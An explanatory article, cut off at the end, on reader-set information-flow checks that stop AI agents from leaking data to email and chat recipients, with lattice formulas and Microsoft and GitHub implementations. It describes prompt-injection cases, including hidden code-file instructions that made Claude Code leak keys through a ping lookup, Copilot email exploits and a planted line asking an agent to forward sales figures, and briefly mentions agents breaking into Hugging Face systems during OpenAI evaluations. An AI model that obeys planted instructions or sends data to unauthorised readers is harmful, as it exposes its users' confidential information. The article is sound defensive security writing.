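# Reader-set checks on what AI agents send to email recipients and group chats

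## How does an agent come to send information to the wrong people?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as functions that read email, search files or post in a group chat. To work through an inbox or answer colleagues, an agent needs access to much of what its user can read, and it can then send some of this to people who had no right to see it. A reader-set check guards against such leaks. Software outside the model labels each piece of data with a list of the people who may read it, and a message goes out only if every recipient is on the list for every piece of data used to produce it. The method belongs to information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere have been adapting it to agents since about 2024.

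### The agent loop

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for software developers, illustrates the problem with an office example. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but is not yet allowed to see them.

The software that runs the agent first puts together a text for the model, containing the system message (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool and its parameters, and Alex's request. The model then either answers in ordinary language or requests a tool call by naming a function and supplying its arguments (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Either way, it produces only text. The surrounding software recognises a tool call by its fixed structure, typically in the data format JSON.

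The model might begin by requesting a function called `read_emails`. The software runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The model's context, which is all the text it receives at a given step, now contains both Priya's figures and Marco's email. The model's next output might be a call to `send_message`, with Marco as the recipient and a reply as the content. The software runs that call too, appends the result and repeats the process until the model produces a final answer for Alex instead of another call.

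The model never sends an email itself. Costa and colleagues leave it to the application whether to execute a call. In their own design, the loop checks each call against a policy just before the tool would run, and aborts if the call violates the policy. An operating system controls programs in much the same way. A program has to request access to a file, and the system can refuse regardless of what the request is for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, recommends building agents on this pattern.

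The pattern works only if the check covers every channel, meaning every route by which an agent's actions carry information to others. Some channels are easy to overlook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. It ran `ping`, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable, without approval. `ping` first looks up the machine's name on the network. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent put secret keys into that name, and the lookup carried them to the attacker's server.

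### Two ways Marco gets the figures

Suppose Marco asks how the quarter is going. A reply that quotes Priya's preview answers his question well, and the context may not mention that he isn't allowed to see it. The model writes the reply, the software sends it, and the figures leak without any attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret what users intend and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, add goal pressure, the push to get a task finished, as another cause of leaks without an adversary.

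Alternatively, Marco, or somebody writing in his name, puts a line in the email telling the agent to include the latest message about sales in its reply. This is a prompt injection, text planted in data the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Marco only needs to be able to email Alex. In Costa and colleagues' version, a user asks for a summary of project emails, and one of those emails tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

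Injections work because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Developers can mark off the data with delimiters and train the model not to follow instructions inside them, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around this, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt, and an attacker who can email an agent can usually make many attempts.

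Such attacks have also appeared outside the laboratory. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) disclosed three ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak data through an email. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), the victim did not have to open the email. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and the researchers know of no customers who were harmed by them.

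A filter that recognised every prompt injection would still let the first of Marco's two replies through, because that reply involves no injection. Microsoft offers developers a rule of thumb that covers both replies: a model's mistake or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do at its user's request. On that view, developers should examine the call itself and the data behind it, since there is little point in asking why the model made the call.

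### Why permission to read is not enough

Alex's employer presumably already has access control, meaning rules about who may open what. The mail server lets Alex into his own mailbox and keeps Marco out of it. These rules work correctly in the example, but they don't stop Marco from getting the sales figures. The agent acts with Alex's rights, so the server is correct to let it read Priya's email. Marco then receives the figures in a message addressed to him, which he is allowed to open.

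*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate, because it determines whether an agent can reach a resource but not where the content goes afterwards. Myers and Liskov (1997) had already pointed out in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* that a user who lets someone else read her data can't control how that person distributes it. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) likewise noted that a program that has legitimately read data may pass it on "through error or malice", the same two routes as in Marco's case.

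Sabelfeld and Myers argue that access control provides no way to identify which programs will not leak information, so it cannot limit access to those programs. Identifying them would already require the stronger kind of control that tracks information after a program reads it. This is even harder for a language model, because the same model with the same tools may or may not leak depending on what is in the inbox.

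Tighter gates do not solve the problem either. An agent that may not read Priya's email cannot answer her, and an agent that may not write to Marco cannot answer him about anything. Both actions are harmless on their own, and the leak happens when the agent tells Marco what it read in Priya's email. Kim and colleagues find the same problem with web requests. Fetching a page from a public site is normally fine, unless the address that the agent requests contains confidential data. A fixed list of permitted sites is therefore bound to be either insecure or too restrictive.

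### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control follows the path. Microsoft's article breaks it down into three steps.

1. **Label.** Every piece of data that enters the agent's context gets a label that records who may read it and whether its source is trustworthy.
2. **Propagate.** Whatever the agent derives from the data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. A summary of two documents is open only to people who could read both.
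3. **Check.** Before each tool call, a program called a policy engine compares the labels with a rule and then allows the call, blocks it or asks a human.

The part of the label that lists the permitted readers is the reader set, a term that goes back to Myers and Liskov. Priya's email has a reader set of Alex and Priya, and Marco's has Alex and Marco. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes may go only to Alex. The reader check requires every recipient to be in the reader set of what is sent, so it stops the reply to Marco, whether the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. It would also stop a reply that did not mention sales, because the software does not try to work out which email the model drew on.

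The other part is the trust label, or integrity label in the literature, which marks data either as coming only from trusted sources or as something an attacker may have written. Alex's request and the system message normally count as trusted, while a web page or an email from a stranger does not. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Sabelfeld and Myers credit the computer scientist Biba with the observation that integrity is confidentiality in reverse. The reader set keeps information from going to the wrong destinations, while the trust label keeps it from coming in from the wrong sources. Costa and colleagues mention a finer version that lists everybody who could have written a piece of data. That list grows when the agent combines two pieces, whereas a reader set can only stay the same or shrink.

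The trust check uses this label to allow an action only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. If the software treats Marco's email as untrusted, the check stops the agent from acting on his planted line, because the agent would be deciding to send in a context that contains it. But the check would also block a polite reply to a harmless email from Marco, because the label records only where data came from, and an untrusted source may be honest. The reader check would allow that reply, since an agent that has read only Marco's own email can write back to him freely.

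However, the reader check cannot stop an injection that discloses nothing, such as an order to delete Alex's calendar. Stopping that requires the trust check, which misses plain mistakes. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can corrupt its data without any outside influence, just by computing incorrectly. If every email in Alex's inbox came from a source that the software trusts, the trust check would let the mistaken reply go to Marco with the figures in it.

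Neither check depends on the model to decide whether a message is appropriate, unlike defences that train the model to resist injections, add warnings to the system message or use a second model as a filter. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such defences as probabilistic, because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail. A check on labels always gives the same result for the same labels. As Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge, however, its guarantee holds only if somebody has labelled the data properly and written the right policy.

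### What the attacker can and cannot do

The main papers on labelled agents share most of their threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions are trusted and public, so an attacker can know exactly which model and instructions an injection has to get past. They also assume that the attacker cannot see what passes between the software and the model. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools' code is trusted too.

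The attacker can write some of the data that the agent's tools return and observe some of the effects of its tool calls. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a shop's product reviews and a query of the user's inbox, either of which may return text the attacker wrote. If the agent sends a request to a web server the attacker controls, the attacker sees the requested address and any data the agent put in it. Marco can do both to a limited extent, since he can put text into Alex's inbox and read whatever is sent back to him.

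In these papers, calling a model "trusted" amounts to assuming that it has no hostile aims of its own and that nobody has tampered with it. A trusted model can still make mistakes and obey strangers' emails. *APPA* (2026), another design for labelled agents, instead treats the model as untrusted because injections, hallucinations or poor reasoning may lead it to propose any tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and allows for a model with a hidden backdoor or misaligned goals. It also leaves most tools outside the trusted part of the system.

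The disagreement matters less for the reader check than for the trust check. In the basic design of Costa and colleagues, a message inherits the label of everything in the context, regardless of what the model writes, so the check stops a hostile model from emailing the figures to Marco just as it stops a careless one. The trust check counts a decision as sound if the data behind it is trusted, so a model with aims of its own could take a harmful action even if Alex's request were its only input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites a 2026 case in which agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. The agents were running in OpenAI's internal evaluations with some of their safeguards switched off.

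## What does a reader-set label say, and what exactly does the check compare?

A reader set is a subset S of U, the set of all users the system knows about. Priya's email has S = {Alex, Priya}. Public data has S = U, and nobody may read data labeled with the empty set, ∅. In Microsoft's prototype, the label is a list of account identifiers attached to the tool call as metadata.

The simplest labelling scheme has two values, public and secret. Kim and colleagues label U public and every other reader set secret. Two values are too few for Alex's inbox, because both emails would be secret and a rule against sending secrets out would stop the agent from answering Priya about her own figures.

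### Combining labels

Labels combine by set intersection, which keeps only the people who may read every source. Costa and colleagues give the standard example. If A, B and C may read document x, and B, C and D may read document y, then a text made from both has the label

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A drops out because the text might reveal something from y, and D because it might reveal something from x. Since the label is an intersection, it doesn't depend on the order in which the agent reads its sources or on whether it reads one of them twice. Public data doesn't change the label either, since S ∩ U = S.

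*APPA* includes a proof that combining labels one at a time gives the same result as combining them all at once, so the software can keep a single running label instead of keeping track of everything the agent has read. Since that label can only shrink, it can change at most as many times as there are users. In practice, a few documents may empty it, which is a problem for long tasks.

### Why the formula looks backwards

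Let R stand for the channel readers, meaning everyone who will be able to read what goes out through a channel. The reader check requires all of them to be in S:

R ⊆ S.

Costa and colleagues write the same condition as S ⊑ R, which looks like the reverse if you read ⊑ as the subset sign. A ⊑ B means that label B is at least as strict as label A, so data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. A label with fewer readers is stricter, so {Alex} is above {Alex, Priya} in this ordering, and U is at the bottom.

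The two formulas agree. Costa and colleagues require labels to form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, or join, written ⊔. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. In any lattice, A ⊑ B holds exactly when A ⊔ B = B. For reader sets the join is intersection, so S ⊑ R holds exactly when S ∩ R = R, which means everybody in R is also in S.

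The direction of the ordering is only a convention. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning introduced the lattice approach in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and one of her examples runs the other way. Its labels are sets of record types, such as medical, financial and criminal. A combination of medical and financial information may flow only into a file whose label includes both types. Larger sets are therefore stricter, and labels combine by union. *APPA* uses reader sets but reverses the ordering.

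| Source | What the set lists | Stricter label | How two labels combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | People who may read the data | Smaller set, ranked higher | Intersection, called the join |
| *APPA* | People who may read the data | Smaller set, ranked lower | Intersection, called the meet |
| Denning's record types | Types of information in the data | Larger set, ranked higher | Union, called the join |

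Kolluri and colleagues write the check as an upper limit on a label. For a call `send(R, d)`, which sends data d to recipients R, the label on d may be at most (⊤, R). The first item is the limit on the trust label, and ⊤ is the top of the ordering, so any trust label is acceptable. The second item is the reader check, which does not depend on whether the data came from an attacker.

### Working through some messages

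The agent's reply to Marco, written after it has read both emails, has the label

S = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The channel readers are R = {Marco}. Marco is not in {Alex}, so the check fails. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the calculation would be

S = {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco},

and the reply could go out, sales figures included, because Marco would already have them.

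Even then, the agent could not write to Priya. It has now read Marco's email, which she never received, so she is not in S. A single reply to both of them would fail for the same reason.

Now suppose the agent has read only one email, in which Priya sent the figures to Alex, Marco and a colleague named Dana. Alex asks the agent to pass them on to Marco, Dana and Sam. Then S = {Alex, Priya, Marco, Dana} and R = {Marco, Dana, Sam}. The whole message fails because Sam is not in the reader set. All three recipients would get the same text, so the check can't approve it for only Marco and Dana. The agent could instead write to just Marco and Dana. Then R = {Marco, Dana}, and the message passes.

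Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat software does this sum directly. It takes the members of the chat, removes everyone in the reader set of the content and looks at who is left. If nobody is left, the message goes out automatically. Otherwise the user gets a request for approval that lists the people who would newly learn the content. (The policy also has an exception for decisions that rest on trusted data, which belongs with the trust check.)

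Some channels, such as comments on a public code repository, are open to everyone. For these channels, R = U, and U ⊆ S holds only if S = U, so only public data may go through. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved web hosts the same way, since anyone might be running the server.

### Labels in the agent loop

So far the labels have been attached to finished messages, but for the check to work, the software has to carry them through every step of the agent loop. Costa and colleagues split that software into a planner, which picks the next action, and a planning loop, which carries it out. The action can be to query the model, call a tool, or finish with an answer to the user. Every message and action has a label, and the steps below follow the reader set through Alex's inbox.

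1. **The request arrives.** The system message and Alex's request count as trusted and public by default, so their reader set is U. The planner adds them to the conversation history. It keeps one label for the whole history, which combines the labels of all the messages in it.
2. **The loop queries the model.** The model's output gets the combined label of the history and the tool descriptions. At this point that is still U. The output is a request to call `read_emails`.
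3. **The planner turns the output into an action.** The function name and each argument get separate labels. In this basic planner, all of them are copies of the label on the model's output.
4. **The loop checks the action.** Reading the inbox sends nothing to anyone else, so the call may go ahead.
5. **The tool runs and the loop labels the result.** The new label combines those of the function call, its arguments and any stored data that the tool may have read. Because the tool has read both emails, the result has the label {Alex}.
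6. **The planner adds the result to the history.** The label of the history falls from U to {Alex}, and the loop queries the model again.
7. **The model requests `send_message`.** The function name, the recipient and the text all carry the label {Alex}. The loop compares the label on the text with R = {Marco} and refuses the call.

In the formal version of the loop, the whole run ends there. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead had the software block the call and add a notice to the conversation so that the model could try something else.

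Costa and colleagues copy the label of the whole context onto the model's output as a deliberate precaution, because they have no precise way to track which parts of the input shaped the output. The default in step 1 is much less cautious. If Alex types a colleague's salary into the request, it enters the conversation as public data, and the reader check doesn't limit where it goes next unless developers have given the request a stricter label.

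Labels also stay on any data that the tool stores after the call. If Marco had been copied in and the message had gone out, the stored data would have received the label {Alex, Marco}. An agent that later read the copy in Alex's sent folder would come under the same restriction. Without this rule, an agent could remove a label by storing data and reading it back.

Separate labels for the function name and the arguments become useful once an agent can pass on data that the model has not read. In the basic planner, the two labels are always identical. In Microsoft's example, a call to post in a Teams channel is untrusted and public as a whole, while the text of the post is trusted and readable by two named users. The reader check uses the label on the text, while the trust check mainly uses the label on the call, because that label shows what the decision to send was based on.

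The final answer to Alex also carries a label, but the loop doesn't check it. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless, and mention that developers who disagree can move the check earlier in the loop. *APPA* treats the user as another recipient who must pass the check. The difference matters when an agent has access to data that its current user isn't allowed to see.

### Tools that read and send at once

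Checking the labels on an action just before it runs can miss a leak when the tool itself fetches what it sends. *APPA* describes a test tool, `share_legal_packet`, that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. The agent has not read the ledger before the call, so the agent's label may still be U, which lets any recipient pass the check. The label shrinks only when the result comes back, after the ledger has been sent. An ordinary email-forwarding function could have the same flaw if its only arguments were a message number and an address.

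*APPA* addresses this by making each tool declare in advance which label its data will have. The software combines the declared label with the agent's current one and runs the reader check on the result. In the ledger case, the declaration limits S to people who may see the ledger, so the check stops the email before the tool reads anything. If a tool runs, the software also checks the data it returns before the model sees it. This second check catches a wrong declaration, but too late to recall an email the tool has already sent. The guarantee for such tools therefore depends on their declarations being correct.

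### What Denning's model contributes

The loop checks each call separately and never reviews the whole task. Denning's model explains why this can be enough. In the model, processes move information between objects such as files and variables. Each object has a security class, a rule determines how classes combine, and a relation determines which class may flow into which. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

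Denning argues that any sensible flow relation has to be transitive. If information may move from A to B, and from B to C, then it may move from A to C, because a program could take it there in two steps anyway. It follows that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is. For an agent, this means that no series of individually approved messages can carry labelled content to someone outside its reader set, as long as the labels stay attached. (What an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions is a separate problem.)

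She derives the rule for combining classes in a similar way. Both inputs must be allowed to flow into the result's class. It must also be the least strict such class, so any place that may receive each input separately may also receive the combination. She reasons that a program could copy the two inputs there one after the other and combine them on arrival.

With reader sets, anyone who may read two documents may also read a summary of both. This is logical, since that person could write the summary themselves, but organisations don't always want it. In Denning's example, a database has a list of names and a list of salaries, and the pairs of names and salaries can have a class of their own. That class can keep the pairs from someone who may see only one of the lists, but not from someone who may see both. Intersecting reader sets has the same limit, so a developer who wants Dana to read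 two files but never a text that connects them needs an additional rule.

Denning also covers messages with several recipients. Information may flow to a group of destinations exactly when it may flow to the greatest lower bound of their classes, which is the strictest class that is no stricter than any of them. For Marco, Dana and Sam, whose classes are {Marco}, {Dana} and {Sam}, that bound is the union {Marco, Dana, Sam}. Comparing R with the union once therefore gives the same answer as comparing R with each of the three classes separately.

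Her paper also describes a precedent for the running label on the conversation. In the Privacy Restriction Processor, which Leo Rotenberg designed in 1974, each process carried the combined class of everything it had read. An agent's context label works the same way.

### Owners, and what a single set leaves out

Reader sets in their original form contained more information than the ones that agents now use. In the decentralized label model of Myers and Liskov, a label records the owners of the data, meaning the people or organisations it came from, and each owner has a separate reader set. The label

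{o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}

means that owner o1 lets r1 and r2 read the data, while owner o2 lets r2 and r3 read it. Only r2 has the consent of both. Myers and Liskov call the intersection of all the owners' lists the effective reader set, and data may leave through a channel only if the channel's readers are within it. Their version of the check also recognises groups. A person passes if she can act for a listed reader, as a member of a team can act for the team.

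The owners matter when somebody wants to relax a restriction. An owner can add readers to its own list or withdraw the list altogether, but cannot touch anyone else's. Myers and Liskov, in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), illustrate this with a man named Bob, who uses a program called WebTax to prepare his tax return. Bob's tax data has the label {Bob: Bob}. The program also draws on a private database that belongs to its maker, Preparer, with the label {Preparer: Preparer}. The finished form depends on both and has the label

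{Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}.

The two lists have no reader in common, so nobody may read the form, not even Bob. But Preparer may decide that the form reveals too little of its database to matter. WebTax, acting with Preparer's authority, then removes Preparer's part of the label. This leaves {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read his tax return. Bob's restriction stays in place, so Preparer cannot publish his income.

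With a single set per label, the same calculation gives {Bob} ∩ {Preparer} = ∅. The reader check would correctly refuse to release the form to anyone. However, the empty set does not record Bob or Preparer, so the software could not determine from it whose consent would help or who could read the form afterwards.

Alex's inbox raises the same difficulty. If the sender of each email is its owner, the full label on the agent's reply is

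{Priya: Alex, Priya; Marco: Alex, Marco}.

The effective reader set is {Alex}, as before. If Priya decides that Marco may see the figures, she adds him to her list, the effective reader set becomes {Alex, Marco}, and the reply can go out. Marco can't make this change himself, because withdrawing his own list would leave Priya's unchanged. The flat label {Alex} shows that Marco is missing but not that Priya left him out.

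Myers and Liskov considered giving each label one list of owners and one list of readers. They rejected this compromise because it would weaken declassification, the deliberate release of data to someone outside its reader set. If Priya agreed to add Marco as a reader, the label wouldn't show whether another owner's restriction also kept him out. The labels of Costa and colleagues and of *APPA* record no owners.

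This simplification doesn't affect the reader check itself, which needs only the effective reader set. It becomes a problem when a message fails the check and somebody has to decide whether to send it anyway. Under Microsoft's design, the agent's user, Alex, decides. In Myers and Liskov's model, Alex would have no authority to do so, because he is a reader of Priya's email and not its owner.

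## Where do the two lists of readers come from?

The reader check takes S and R as given, but the software that runs it has to estimate both. Call the estimates S′ and R′. Suppose S′ contains only people who really may read the data, and R′ contains everybody who will really be able to read the message. A message that passes the check then satisfies

R ⊆ R′ ⊆ S′ ⊆ S,

so it is safe even if neither estimate is accurate. Leaving an authorised reader out of S′, or putting too many people into R′, only blocks messages that could have gone out. An extra name in S′ or a missing name in R′ can let a leak through, and the comparison itself gives no sign that anything is wrong.

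### Who may read an email, a file or a post

The header is the obvious source for an email's list of readers. Costa and colleagues count the sender and the recipients, and they note that people may have shared the email more widely. If Priya has since forwarded her sales figures to Dana, the copy in Alex's inbox still gives S′ = {Alex, Priya}, so the check stops the agent from discussing the figures with Dana. This mistake is inconvenient but leaks nothing. Blind copies cause the same mistake, because the header Alex receives does not list the people in the Bcc field.

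Quoting an email can also reveal who was blind-copied on it, which a reader set doesn't cover. Suppose Priya emails Dana and blind-copies Alex. All three are allowed to read the email, so Alex's agent can quote it in a message to Dana. Dana already has the email, but the quotation shows her that Alex received a copy.

An email's header records who received it on one occasion. A file's access list and a channel's member list show who may read the contents now, and these lists can change after the agent has read them. If Dana loses access to a folder on Tuesday, a label from Monday still includes her, and the agent could send her a summary of documents she can no longer open. The timing of the lookup therefore matters. In their tests, Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool in a small program that worked out the labels whenever the tool read something, instead of labeling all the data once in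 advance.

### One label per result or one per field

A single tool call can return data with different readers, as `read_emails` does for Alex. Costa and colleagues allow a label on a whole structured result or on any part of it, down to a single field. In practice, they labelled each field of an email but went only one level deep, so a record nested inside another had one label for all its contents.

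The code-hosting platform GitHub chose a single label per result for its own tool server because the result reaches the agent as one block of text, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, the reference page for the code that defines these labels. Once the block is in the context, the model can copy any part of it anywhere. A separate "public" label on one item could lead the software to release text that might include the private item next to it.

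The two designs are more similar than they look. If the model reads both of Alex's emails, anything it writes gets the label {Alex} under either design. Separate labels are useful if the software can keep the parts separate, for example by storing some in hidden variables outside the model's context.

### How labels travel between programs

Tools often run on separate servers, so a label has to get from the server that holds the data to the software that runs the agent. Many agents connect to such servers through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol lets either side attach extra information to a message in a field named `_meta`. Microsoft's prototype puts the labels there, in both tool calls and results. Programs that do not recognise the labels can still exchange messages.

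Each label has a key that identifies the part of the message it covers. The keys are in JSONPath, a notation for locating parts of structured data, where `$` stands for the whole message and `$.arguments.content` for the argument that holds the text. The confidentiality value is either a word such as "public" or a list of user IDs, which is the reader set. For Alex's inbox, the labels on the result might look like this, with names in place of IDs and without the trust labels:

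```
"$.emails[0]": { "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"] }
"$.emails[1]": { "confidentiality": ["alex", "marco"] }
```

A label applies to everything inside the part it covers. It also passes up to any enclosing part without its own label, so the whole result gets the label {Alex}.

Servers that don't support this scheme send no labels. Microsoft has published a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and such a server and adds the labels. A developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results and write a short function that works out their labels. Microsoft also suggests a cruder method that needs no such function. It treats a tool's result as possibly containing anything in the tool's arguments, and it labels the results of any tool that requires a login as private.

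### How GitHub's labels changed

Under the basic rule for GitHub's server, anyone may read a public repository (a project's collection of files and discussions), but only collaborators may read a private one. The developers worked out the details in public in May 2026, and their drafts included too many readers in some cases and too few in others.

For the tool that reads files, *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) listed only the owner as a reader of a private repository. This was a placeholder, because fetching the full list of collaborators takes further requests to GitHub. It made S′ too small, which is safe. But the draft also labelled a file public if it failed to look up whether the repository was private. After a review, the server left the label out in such cases.

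Searches were harder because one search can match several repositories. gokhanarkan (2026), in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*, at first labelled the whole result public if any of the repositories was public. Suppose a search matches a public repository and a private one that Alex and Dana may read. The correct label is

U ∩ {Alex, Dana} = {Alex, Dana},

but the draft gave U, so the agent could have posted Alex and Dana's private discussions anywhere. The draft's own tests expected the wrong answer. A human reviewer pointed out that a reader of the combined result needs access to every private repository in it, and gokhanarkan changed the rule to intersection.

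The same draft contained a subtler mistake, in code that looked cautious because it allowed only one reader. If GitHub returned an empty list of collaborators, the code substituted the repository's owner. If the owner was also a collaborator on another private repository in the results, the intersection was then {owner} instead of ∅. An automated review by GitHub's Copilot caught the mistake.

These lookups also took many requests. A search that returned 30 results from 30 private repositories needed 60, two for each repository. That may be one reason the developers soon stopped sending lists. Since version 1.0.5 of the code, which pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) dates to 18 May, the label has contained only the word "public" or "private". The agent's software looks up the actual readers when a message is about to go out. This avoids the lookup if the agent sends nothing, and it keeps anyone who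 has lost access in the meantime out of S′.

However, the label "private" does not identify the repository. If a result combines data from several private repositories, the agent's software needs another source to determine which collaborator lists to look up and intersect. Secret gists, which are text snippets that GitHub doesn't list publicly, are also labeled "private", but they have no list of readers. Anyone with a gist's web address can open it, and GitHub has no record of everyone who has received that address.

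A public repository can also contain private data. According to pkg.go.dev, only people with permission to change a repository may list its collaborators, so the server always labels that list private. Draft releases, security alerts and unpublished security advisories are also private. A rule that copied the repository's label would have made S′ too large for all of these.

### When nobody has set a label

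Leaving out a label after a failed lookup is safe only if the agent's software treats unlabelled data cautiously. In an example setting that Kim and colleagues give for Flowsh, their command shell for agents, a file without a label counts as untrusted and readable only by the user. That makes S′ = {Alex}, so a missing label can block a message but cannot expose the file to anyone else.

Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, also treats unlabelled tool results as untrusted, but it treats them as public. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, meaning that a mistake leads to a refusal. That is correct for the trust check but not for confidentiality. If a developer connects the agent to a payroll database and forgets to label the tool, the tool's output counts as public, and only the trust check can stop the agent from sending it out. Developers can change the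 default.

Agent Framework also has no reader sets. Its confidentiality labels have three levels: public, private and user identity, which covers credentials and personal data. Each tool that sends something out can have a maximum level. Priya's figures and Marco's question would both be private, so a tool for internal email with a maximum of "private" could send the figures to Marco. Levels can keep company data off a public website, but they can't be used to let one colleague see private data and not another.

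### Labels that get lost

Many organisations already label documents and emails with categories such as "Confidential". These categories are not reader sets, but they are a tempting source for anyone who needs labels. Microsoft's guidance for administrators of its Copilot assistant lists several gaps in them:

- A team in the chat software Teams can have the label "Confidential", but the messages in its channels do not inherit it. When Copilot summarises those messages, the summary shows no label.
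- The label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date or the recipients. A question about Monday's meetings therefore gets an unlabelled answer, even if the guest list is the sensitive part.
- Copilot has no access to labels from other organisations, so it cannot make use of a partner company's "Confidential" mark.

Software that built its reader sets from these labels would have to use its default where a label is missing. For the channel messages, the member list would be a better source than the team's label.

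Labels can also disappear between sessions. An agent might save a summary of Priya's figures to a file, and a week later a new session starts with an empty context. If only the old conversation held the label, the new session would find the file unlabeled. Kim and colleagues therefore store the label with the file, in small extra fields that the operating system keeps for it. A later command that opens the file recovers the label, even if it reaches the file through a different path.

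In Flowsh, a file created by a command gets the combined label of the agent's context and everything the command has read. If the command changes an existing file, Flowsh also keeps the file's existing restrictions. File names have a separate label, which Flowsh stores with the folder, because a name such as `layoffs-march.xlsx` can reveal a secret on its own.

The agent must not be able to edit these labels. Flowsh discards any label a command writes and substitutes its own. Programs outside the agent's restricted environment can still change labels, because Kim and colleagues trust the rest of the user's computer.

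Most of Flowsh's inaccuracies make S′ smaller than it needs to be. Opening a file counts as reading all of it, and a file that a command reads also restricts any files the command wrote earlier. If the monitoring software misses a file access, it applies the strictest label available. Websites are riskier, because all data from one web server shares a single label. A developer who labels everything from GitHub as public also labels the private repositories as public.

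A stored reader set also goes out of date. A list of a project's readers saved in May will still include somebody who left the project in June. Storing a reference to the project and looking up its current members would solve this, but the label would then stop working whenever the lookup failed.

### Who will receive the message

For an email, R′ must include everyone in the To, Cc and Bcc fields, and it is easy to forget a field. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to email accounts, publishes sample code that checks all three before an agent sends anything. The code also has a preview mode that lets developers inspect the recipients without sending the email, but it returns only the To field, so developers would not see a blind copy to the wrong colleague.

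A mailing list is a bigger problem, because one address can stand for hundreds of people. Suppose Priya sent her preview to Alex and to the sales team's list, and the software recorded the list's address as a reader. A reply to the list would pass the check because its address is in both sets. But if Marco joined the list after Priya sent the preview, the reply would give him figures that she hadn't sent him.

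To prevent this, the software has to compare people instead of addresses. For S′ it needs the list's members at the time of Priya's email, and for R′ it needs the current members. Lists can contain other lists, so it has to keep expanding them until only people are left. If an outside organisation won't disclose who is on its list, the only safe estimate is R′ = U.

Even a personal address can have more than one reader. Marco may have an assistant who handles his mail, or a rule that forwards everything to a private account. The sender usually cannot find out about either, so R′ will sometimes be too small no matter how carefully the software expands it.

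Group chats are easier in one respect, because the chat server has a list of members. In Microsoft's prototype, the policy for posting to a Teams channel calls a function named `ListChannelMembers` with the team and channel from the agent's request. The list comes from the server, so it isn't affected if the model is wrong about who is in the channel. Policies may only call functions that read data and do not reach outside systems, which keeps the check itself from leaking data. If the server returned long lists in several pages, the policy would have to fetch every page, or R′ would leave out everyone after the first page.

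Guests from other companies need no special treatment, because the lookup returns account IDs. If a guest appears in the member list and their ID is not in S′, the message fails. A rule that classified whole channels as internal could overlook the guest. However, both lists must identify people in the same way. If the email tool labels data with addresses and the chat tool returns account IDs, somebody has to translate between them, and an address that the company has reassigned to a new employee could let the wrong person through.

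Another shortcut is to check only the permissions of the person who asks. According to Microsoft's guidance, Channel Agent, its assistant for Teams channels, applies the requesting user's permissions but does not check those of the other members. It may therefore summarise a document in a channel where some members are not allowed to open it. Here R′ contains only the person asking, while R contains everyone in the channel. Microsoft warns the requesting user about this risk and lets administrators turn the assistant off.

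### Members who arrive later

R covers everyone who will be able to read the message, but a member list shows only who can read it now. In a Teams or Slack channel, people who join later can normally read earlier posts. In a Teams group chat, whoever adds a new person decides how much of the history to include. So a post that passes the check today may reach Marco next month, when somebody adds him to the channel.

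For a channel that anyone in the company may join, the safe estimate of R′ is the whole company. A closed channel is harder. The software could label each post and check new members against the label, but this works only if every member is added through the software. When a colleague adds Marco through the ordinary Teams menu, the agent's policy engine doesn't run that check.

Membership can also change between the check and the send. This kind of gap is well known in file systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. The gap is usually short when the decision is automatic. It can last for hours if a person has to approve the message and is away, so the software should look up the members again after the approval. Only the chat server could close the gap completely, by checking the members and posting the message as a single step.

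### Readers who are not on the recipient list

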